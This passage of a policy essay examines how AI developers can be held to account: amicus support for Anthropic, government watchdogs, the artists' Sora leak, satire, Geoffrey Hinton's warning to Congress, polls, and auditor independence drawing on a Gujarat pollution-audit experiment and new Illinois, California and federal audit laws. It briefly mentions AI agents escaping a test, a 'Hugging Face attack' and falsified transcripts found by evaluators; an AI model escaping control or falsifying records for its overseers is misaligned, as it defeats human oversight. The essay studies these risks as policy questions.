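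The other supporters were unusually varied, including 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians and the ACLU (2026). The libertarian Cato Institute joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). Trade associations for technology companies also supported Anthropic, partly because their members feared the same treatment. The docket lists one brief for the government before the September ruling, written by Thayer. People choose whether to file such briefs, so the count is weak evidence of public opinion. But Anthropic had allies whom a lone employee or a three-person nonprofit could hardly have assembled.

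### Who can examine the government's own use of AI

Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, because both cases were about a supplier. People who fear surveillance find it hard to bring the question to court themselves. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show that the government was intercepting their communications or was certain to do so. A person whose records an AI system searches in secret would have the same difficulty.

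Each large federal agency has an inspector general, who can demand the agency's records and reports to both its head and Congress. The president may remove an inspector general, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email, with immediate effect, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. Eight sued, and that September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law. She refused to reinstate the eight because Trump could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. The legal protection therefore amounts to a short delay and a written explanation, and Trump ignored even those requirements without having to take anyone back.

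In December 2025, after Storch had left, the Pentagon inspector general's office published a report under an acting head that faulted Hegseth for sending sensitive information about an air strike over Signal on his personal phone. Career staff can evidently still criticise a sitting secretary, at least over a well-known incident. An obscure AI programme would be a harder test of the office's independence, because few people would notice if it chose not to investigate.

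The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has stronger protection. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him. In July 2025 the GAO reported that uses of generative AI at 11 agencies had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. It took those figures from inventories that agencies must publish. The Pentagon is exempt, so the count excludes the uses that Anthropic and Hegseth argued about.

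The Government Accountability Office can audit the Pentagon, and in 2023 it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. It also hears complaints from companies about federal contracts. But a provision in supply chain law, quoted by Lawfare, rules out such complaints when the government limits disclosure of its decision.

Congressional committees can summon officials and subpoena documents, though the majority party usually decides whether they do. The older supply chain law required Hegseth to tell several committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. Lin found that he sent six identical letters that left this out, and that the Republican-controlled Congress did not ask for more. Pentagon rules also called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth relied on one from Michael instead.

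The press lost some access to the Pentagon in October 2025, when most major news organisations gave up their passes rather than accept rules that threatened reporters who sought unauthorised information. Journalists still reported on the Anthropic talks in January and February 2026, with help from unnamed people who knew about them. Michael then counted that coverage against Anthropic in his risk assessment. This gives the next supplier with doubts a reason not to share them with the press.

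## Artists, satirists and eminent scientists

The artists who publicly opposed OpenAI in November 2024 had far fewer resources than Anthropic had in its dispute with the Pentagon, but OpenAI could also take very little from them. It had let them try Sora, an unreleased model that generates videos from text. On 26 November, some of them published a working connection to Sora on Hugging Face, which let anyone make ten-second clips. They addressed the accompanying open letter to "corporate AI overlords" (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*).

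### The artists who leaked Sora

These artists are probably the closest modern equivalent of a court entertainer in revolt, because OpenAI invited them for their talent and they used the invitation to mock the company. According to OpenAI's account in The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), the artists were volunteers with no duty to use Sora or give feedback, but they had to use it responsibly and not share confidential details.

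The artists said that OpenAI had promised to treat them as testers and creative partners. Their letter, quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024), said the company was instead luring them into "art washing", or lending their good name to the claim that Sora was useful to artists. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator (briefly) leaked in protest by early users*, they also objected to unpaid work and to pressure to mention only Sora's good points. The letter also said that OpenAI had to approve every clip before an artist could share it.

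OpenAI had a decent reason to require review of clips from Sora, its unreleased video model, because one of them might show a politician doing something he never did. But the same rule let the company hold back clips that made Sora look bad, and the public might have taken the rest for a fair sample.

OpenAI shut down the leaked connection after three hours, according to Futurism's *Sora Wounds*. It also appears to have blocked every other early user, including those not involved in the protest. The company rejected the accusations and said that hundreds of artists had helped it choose new features and safeguards. On 9 December, less than two weeks after the artists' leak, it released Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers.

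It is unclear how many of the other testers agreed with the protest. More than 600 artists signed the letter, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024), but the letter said only about 300 had access, so many of the signers must have been outsiders. A filmmaker could reasonably think early use of a new tool was a fair exchange for a few comments. Even the protesters said they did not object to AI as a tool for art.

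The artists had seen Sora's videos but not its training data or safety tests, so they could tell the public more about how OpenAI treated its testers than about the model.

### What satire does to its audience

Satirists who have no access to lose can reach many more people. In August 2025 the cartoon *South Park* showed ChatGPT flattering a character into a ridiculous business plan. Millions of people watch the programme, but by the time the episode aired, OpenAI had already withdrawn an unusually flattering version of its GPT-4o model in April, after users complained.

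Research gives little reason to expect such jokes to change minds. Burgers and Brugman (2022), in *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion*, combined 70 experiments with 22,969 participants, comparing satirical news with ordinary news and with messages that contained no relevant information. Satirical news did not generally change people's attitudes. *From Punchlines to Punches* (2023), a later analysis of 33 studies of political satire with 7,469 participants, also found no general persuasive advantage.

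Averages like these can hide wide variation. *More engagement equals more persuasion?* (2025) notes that individual studies have found large effects on attitudes, small ones and none at all. Some jokes probably persuade some audiences, but it is hard to predict which ones will.

A comic report about AI agents will probably teach viewers more than an unrelated clip, but a plain news report might teach them as much. Satire is more likely to add something when the subject is too dull for most people to follow in the news. In 2011 the American comedian Stephen Colbert set up a real political fundraising committee on his show to demonstrate how little the law restricted such committees. Like You Meng with the king's horse, he took a bad idea further. *Stephen Colbert's Civics Lesson* (Hardy, Gottfried, Winneg and Jamieson, 2014) reports survey evidence that his viewers knew more about campaign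 finance, and that watching his show was more closely linked to this knowledge than watching ordinary news was, though his viewers may have been more curious about politics to begin with.

The terms of an evaluator's contract are about as dull as campaign finance, so a comedian could help by explaining them. But satire is a poor way to win over someone who trusts OpenAI. The experiments also mostly measure what audiences think shortly afterwards, which is little evidence of whether a chief executive or a minister will act differently after being mocked.

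Television satirists also have employers. In July 2025 Colbert called a $16 million settlement between his network's parent company, Paramount, and President Trump a "big fat bribe". Three days later the network, CBS, announced that his show would end the following May. CBS said the decision was purely financial, and the show was reportedly losing a lot of money, so the timing does not prove retaliation. A comedian would have similar reason to worry about mocking an AI company that did business with their channel.

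### What protects Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton can get officials to listen without using humour. His work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Google bought his start-up in 2013, reportedly for $44 million, and he worked at Google for the next ten years. He resigned in May 2023, aged 75, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He also said Google had acted very responsibly.

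Hardly anybody can punish Geoffrey Hinton for what he says. At 78 he does not need another job, a promotion or a research grant, and the sale of his company left him well off. No AI company can take away his Nobel Prize or his scientific reputation. On the day he won the prize, he said he was particularly proud that one of his students had fired Sam Altman, a remark an OpenAI employee could not have made so freely. He meant Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman from OpenAI for a few days in 2023.

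Few people can copy Hinton, because it takes a career to become as secure as he is. A 28-year-old researcher may have unvested shares, a work visa that depends on an employer, and another forty years of needing references. Hinton became this outspoken only after he had made his money and left Google. A scientist who waits until it is just as safe to criticise a company will usually have left it by then, and will no longer see its unreleased models or incident reports.

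Hinton depends on published evidence and on what former colleagues tell him. That is enough for a general warning, but he could not have discovered the falsified transcripts that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI. But he can use his reputation to support people who have seen more and are easier to punish, as he did with the "Right to Warn" letter.

### His warning to Congress

On 16 September 2026 Hinton spoke to members of Congress at a private briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders had arranged. Asked afterwards how long Congress had to set limits on AI, he said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) also reports his reasons, which were that AI had begun to design better AI and that many researchers now expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a few years instead of the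 30 or 50 they had once expected. He called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl".

The announced speakers also included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra of METR (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). All three are worried about advanced AI, so the politicians would have benefited from hearing a sceptic as well.

Yann LeCun would have been an obvious choice for the jester's role. As a young researcher he worked with Hinton, and he later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text, lack a sound model of the physical world and plan poorly. He also expects engineers to make later designs safe step by step, as they did with jet engines. In 2024 he said that somebody should have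 at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before anyone worried about controlling superintelligence.

That remark looks complacent after the Hugging Face attack. LeCun could still be right that human-level AI requires a different design, although he now runs a company trying to build one, which gives him a commercial interest in the claim.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think even very capable AI will change the world slowly, because businesses and public bodies take decades to reorganise around a new technology, and people can limit what it is allowed to do in the meantime. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict who may develop advanced AI, since restrictions could concentrate power in a few companies. Their argument is persuasive for hospitals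 and law firms, but less reassuring about agents that escape from a test, which can do harm without any customer adopting them.

Hinton's own record is another reason for caution. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly and got the timing wrong, but was right about the direction.

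His one-year deadline for Congress deserves similar caution. It is also nearly impossible to test, because nobody will be able to tell in September 2027 whether the last chance for control has just passed. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana took a more defensible position after the briefing. According to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a South Korean report based on NBC's, he argued that even a 1 per cent chance of AI endangering humanity would be worth taking seriously. This justifies acting before the scientists agree, but it doesn't settle which law Congress should pass.

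### How far the public agrees

A week after the briefing, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked Americans about the speed of AI development. They interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September. The sample came from a panel that NORC recruits at random, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) report these results:

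| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of AI development in the US | "Too fast" 64%; "about right" 27%; "too slow" 8% |
| "Too fast", by party | Democrats 76%; Republicans 54% |
| Keeping AI under human control as a government priority | "Extremely" or "very" important: about 80% |
| President Trump's handling of AI | Approve 31%; disapprove 67% |
| Party trusted to handle AI better | Democrats 23%; Republicans 21%; neither 39% |

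Hinton's general worry is therefore common, even among Republicans. But the question about human control was easy to agree with because it mentioned no trade-off. The published results also don't show whether people believe his forecast. And the interviews came at the end of a month in which warnings from Altman, Amodei and Hinton were all in the news, so some of the concern may fade.

A second poll did include a trade-off. For CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Respondents preferred slowing AI down to stopping it completely, which very few wanted, yet most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Politicians who support a pause and those who oppose it could both quote this poll.

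### What officials did next

Sanders had invited both parties, but Kennedy was the only Republican who came, according to SBS. Armstrong could insult the archbishop to his face, but Hinton was speaking mostly to people who could not pass a law without their absent colleagues, because Republicans controlled both houses of Congress.

Two days before the briefing, President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The following week he told the United Nations that his country rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI", as quoted in Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

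The House of Representatives went home that week until after the November elections. Its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said that AI companies could choose to slow down on their own, but that a moratorium would give China the lead. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, demanded immediate action. However, WVIA's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found that Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to win at least one chamber.

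Kennedy had tried to get the Senate to quickly pass a bill meant to stop AI agents from escaping human control. The bill needed unanimous consent, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. Kennedy complained that Congress could not even break wind.

On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it by name, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance of passing. Sanders and Casar had announced the bill on 3 September, so Hinton's briefing did not prompt it.

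The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic came from an investigation that had also begun before the briefing. In early October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI and talk to consumers and public interest groups, according to CBS News. He still opposed slowing down. By 4 December, the main federal response to the warnings was the voluntary accord he had signed with the companies. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that Democrats would take over Congress in the new year but would still find it hard to pass limits on AI.

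Hinton's earlier campaigns had mixed results. He supported SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. In April 2025 he signed a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's restructuring, and a month later the company gave up the most contested part of the plan. The attorneys general had to approve or refuse a specific plan, whereas members of Congress could agree with him that the matter was urgent and leave for the recess without acting.

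## How pay and appointment affect critics, and what audit laws require

Nobody hires Geoffrey Hinton to judge an AI company, so no company can replace him with a milder critic, but an auditor is easier to replace. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to have an outside audit every year, but each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. A similar arrangement worked badly when economists tested it on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

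### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and reports to the state regulator. The scheme already had sensible rules against cheating. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for an inaccurate report.

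*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these rules had largely failed. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors had evidently skipped some measurements.

With the regulator's help, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The experiment covered 2009 and 2010 and changed four things.

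| Change | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result |
| Central pool | Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit |
| Rechecks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically ten days later |
| Pay for accuracy (second year only) | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 |

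Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked plants audited under the old rules. Their auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the rechecks were above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough to comply with the law but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant complied. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 per cent.

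Plants under the new rules also polluted less, though almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest ones. Honest audits made plants cleaner only where the regulator was likely to punish them. The regulator often threatened to close plants that exceeded a limit tenfold, or cut off their electricity or water, but rarely did so to plants slightly above the limit. The share of readings within the limits therefore hardly changed.

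### What the experiment cannot separate

Random assignment, the central pool and the rechecks all began together, so there is no way to tell from the experiment how much each contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test each measure separately. They also thought some measures would be useless alone, since a plant that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if someone else pays.

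The evidence on two of the changes is weaker. The pollution auditors reported had been falling for a year and jumped when pay for accuracy began, but something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after a college rechecked one of their plants, which suggests that the fear of being caught improves accuracy by itself.

In Gujarat, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants assigned to it by lot than at plants that had hired it. The difference therefore did not arise simply because the new rules attracted more honest firms. An AI developer that defends its choice of evaluator by citing the evaluator's good reputation is relying on something that mattered less in Gujarat than the rules the auditor worked under.

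Duflo and colleagues warn that two years may be too short to see every effect. For example, the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors whose work they rechecked.

### When hiding a fault pays

A simple calculation shows why the changes work better together. Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault in a developer's safety procedures. The chance that the developer renews the contract is q after a good report and r after a bad one, and renewal is worth V to the auditor. If the auditor hides the fault, there is a chance p that somebody exposes this, which would cost the auditor L. An auditor who cares only about money gains by hiding the fault when:

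(q − r)V > pL

These numbers are invented for illustration. Renewal is worth $2 million to the auditor, who has a 90 per cent chance of getting it after a good report and a 40 per cent chance after a bad one. There is a 5 per cent chance of exposure, which would cost the auditor $4 million in lost business. If a public body draws auditors by lot instead, the auditor has a 30 per cent chance of getting the next contract whether the report is good or bad. Rechecks raise the chance of exposure to 20 per cent.

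| Arrangement | Gain from hiding the fault, (q − r)V | Expected loss, pL | Does hiding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, no rechecks | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Developer chooses, with rechecks | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | Yes, but only just |
| Random assignment, no rechecks | $0 | $200,000 | No |
| Random assignment, with rechecks | $0 | $800,000 | No |

With these numbers, rechecks alone would work only if the chance of exposure rose above 25 per cent. Random assignment alone seems to solve the problem unless the developer promises the auditor other work in return for a favourable report. If that work were worth $500,000, the auditor would again profit from hiding the fault, because the expected loss without rechecks is only $200,000. Adding rechecks would raise the expected loss enough to make hiding the fault unprofitable.

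Many auditors would report the fault even if they lost money by doing so. The calculation also applies to evaluators who take no fee, if V stands for access instead of money. METR was in that position at OpenAI because it needed developers to keep inviting it in. Paying METR from a pool would not have helped with that, but a right to return regardless of what it wrote would have.

### What sponsors do to drug trials

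Medicine has much more data on paid research, though no experiment as clean as Gujarat's. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) examined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 of 100 company-sponsored ones would.

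In the six papers that compared studies' conclusions with their results, the two also matched less often when a company had paid for the study. Doctors who read only the conclusions would therefore get too favorable an impression of the results.

Standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, listed ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how it frames the question, designs the study and selects which results to report. For example, a company might test its new drug against a weak dose of an older one. This would make the new drug look better even if everyone who worked on the trial measured and reported honestly.

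However, sponsors were not assigned at random. Companies may pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to expect to work, so some of the difference may reflect sensible choices rather than bias. The review also provides better evidence of how often sponsored studies come out favourable than of how much they exaggerate. Nineteen papers compared the size of the benefit, but the reviewers could not combine the results because the papers reported their data differently, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*.

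For AI, the list of ways to influence a study may matter more than the 1.27 figure. A developer can limit an evaluator's questions even when the evaluator takes no fee, as OpenAI did with METR.

AI evaluators could borrow a partial remedy from medicine. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register in advance, so readers can notice when a registered trial's results never appear. If evaluators publicly registered their tests before running them, a developer could still redact a result, but people would know the test had taken place.

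### Appointed dissenters

Appointment, like payment, can weaken a critic. Some groups appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against whatever the others favour. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written beforehand. Two of them agreed with the participant that the payment should be low. In some groups, the third argued for a high payment. Some participants believed that this was the dissenter's real opinion, while others heard the same arguments but knew that the experimenter had asked for them.

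An early study found that a devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then measured the number and quality of solutions people proposed. Sincere dissenters did better than every kind of devil's advocate, including one who the others knew agreed with the assigned position. Being appointed seems to have weakened the dissent even when the dissenter believed it. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending" (*Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*).

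Appointed critics can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions than groups that held a structured debate between opposing plans, but they took longer. This doesn't contradict Nemeth, because the study didn't test sincere dissenters.

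These were short discussions in which the critic had only arguments to offer. An outside evaluator can bring evidence, such as proof that a transcript was falsified, and being appointed to look for it doesn't make that evidence weaker. Nemeth's results apply more directly to a developer's board that asks one director to argue against releasing a model. The board would probably do better to include someone who really doubts that the model is safe. A court jester had a similar handicap to the assigned director's, because everyone knew that mocking the king was his job.

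### What the new laws require

Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, and members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill builds on a June discussion draft, which some entries below rely on.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Yes, every year, if Congress passes it |
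| Who picks the auditor? | The developer | The company that wants an assessment; the state approves verifiers | Probably the developer, from a list of licensed verifiers |
| Who pays? | The developer, but not according to the result | The assessed company, at market rates and not according to the result | Probably the developer |
| What access does the law guarantee? | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | None | "Sufficient access" in the June draft |
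| What is published? | A summary and a redacted report | Criteria for verifiers; verifiers also report their methods and funding changes to the state | The developer's safety framework; the June draft sends audits to CAISI |
| Which conflicts are barred? | A financial interest of either party in the other | Dependence on the client's operations or management, or control by the client | The June draft allows CAISI to revoke a licence for serious failures of independence |

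### Illinois

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California and New York also have laws on the largest AI models, but only Illinois requires independent audits. The requirement covers developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the law as a shift from asking companies to describe their safety procedures to making them show that the procedures work.

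The biggest strength of Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is the auditor's right of access. A developer must give its auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the safety documents it publishes. METR had no such right at OpenAI. The act still lets a developer make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies, which would make a long investigation difficult.

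The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but may first remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security or public safety. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. The state Attorney General also receives the redacted version, so the law gives that office no clear right to see the removed material.

The independence rules are weaker. A developer can't offer a bonus for a good report, but it can hire a different auditor the year after a bad one. In the calculation above, q can still be much higher than r. The audit provisions include no rechecks, no licensing of auditors and no limit on how long a developer may keep the same auditor. Illinois requires less on licensing and rotation than Gujarat's old rules, which failed.

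The EU's Digital Services Act, which Cooley compares with the Illinois law, also lets large online platforms hire their own auditors. But they can't hire a firm that sold them related services in the previous year or has audited them for more than ten years running.

A rule like that could affect Accenture, which both evaluates Claude and helps clients adopt it. The Illinois law bars a "financial interest" but doesn't define it, so it is unclear whether a shared business counts.

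The auditor's main task is to judge whether the developer has written, published and followed its own safety framework. Such an audit would fill a gap in OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators. But the developer has a good deal of influence over what the auditor checks, as companies do in drug trials, so a developer that promises little can pass easily.

Employees could make a dishonest audit riskier for the auditor by reporting it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and staff who work on critical safety risks may also use the Attorney General's hotline. A safety researcher who knows that an audit report is misleading could use either one.

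### California

Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, California will approve "independent verification organizations" and has until January 2028 to set the criteria. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the system as voluntary. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no company has to hire a verifier.

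SB 813 gives an approved verifier no right of access, so its access depends on what it negotiates with its client. The verifier must report its methods and any relevant changes in its funding to the state every year, but it doesn't have to report what it found.

The state must also create a procedure for suspending or removing verifiers for reasons such as misrepresentations in an audit report or conflicts of interest that impair their independence. This gives dishonest verifiers more to lose, but somebody has to discover the dishonesty first, and SB 813 does not provide for rechecks.

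A company might volunteer for an audit because a court can consider it if somebody sues over harm caused by the company's AI, although the audit does not settle the case. This gives the company a reasonable incentive to be assessed, but also an incentive to pick the verifier most likely to give a good result.

The other bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A registry can help the public check an auditor's credentials, but it does not stop a company from choosing the most lenient auditor listed.

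### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees. If Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The bill would require annual third-party audits and create licensed verifiers, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Under the June draft, developers would have hired the verifiers and CAISI would have licensed them, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. OpenAI supports independent audits of this kind, CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

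Supporters think competition will make verifiers better. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the verification model, likes the government's power to revoke a verifier's licence if its work does not "hold up in the field".

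But verifiers would compete for the developers' business, not the public's. Competition among Gujarat's auditors pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing it properly. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a similar problem in credit ratings. It compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that the two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

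The threat of losing a licence is also weaker if the government waits for real-world failures before revoking it. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could approve dangerous models for years without causing one. In Gujarat, by contrast, the colleges typically caught a false reading within days because they measured again.

The bill's strongest power is for emergencies. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes government orders restricting models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Fathom wants the government to be able to step in earlier and make companies fix weaknesses. Evidence from Gujarat supports Fathom's position, because the regulator there was lenient with moderate violations and honest audits did little to reduce them.

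The bill could also end the Illinois audits before they begin, because it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers over catastrophic risks. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critical review, the sponsors' summary lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace. The review also criticises the bill for inviting the public to report incidents without protecting employees who do so.

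### Random assignment with few evaluators

Under all of these measures, the company being audited still chooses its auditor. A system closer to the Gujarat experiment would have every large developer pay into a common pool. A public body would set the fee and the main questions, choose an auditor at random from those without conflicts of interest, and pay a second team to recheck part of the work. Anthropic, itself a large developer, has spoken in favour of pooled funding.

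Gujarat had plenty of auditors to choose from. In the first year, 42 audit firms were working in the experiment's two regions, and more wanted to join the new scheme than it needed. Few organisations can properly examine an unreleased AI model. A public body that excluded those with a financial tie to the developer might have only two or three left to choose from.

A lottery does little when there are only three candidates, but a public body could choose the evaluator instead, as long as the developer does not. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to get to know the client, as financial auditors do. An evaluator inside OpenAI also needs weeks to learn the company's systems, so a fixed term of perhaps three years, which the developer could not end early, would make sense.

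Rechecking is the hardest part of the Gujarat audit reforms to apply to AI. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* notes that researchers can rarely observe whether auditors are telling the truth. In Gujarat they could, because a college could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. No such instrument measures whether a model would deceive its developer, and two honest evaluators might disagree. A second team could still check whether the auditor had run the tests it described, read the logs it cited and reported the results accurately.

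The second team would need to see many of the same secrets, and developers would reasonably worry about leaks. They could require the team to work on their premises, as Illinois lets them do with auditors. The team would also cost far more than in Gujarat, where the researchers estimated that the whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant. Running AI models to read the evidence was expensive even for three investigators at OpenAI, but a pool funded by the largest developers could afford it.

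Illinois could get part of the benefit without a pool if developers kept paying but the Attorney General chose the auditor and set the fee and term. A developer then could not withhold a contract after a bad report. The Attorney General would need expert advice, and a governor friendly to the industry might pressure the office. But Illinois voters elect the Attorney General separately from the governor, so a developer would have to influence an elected official instead of hiring a different auditor.
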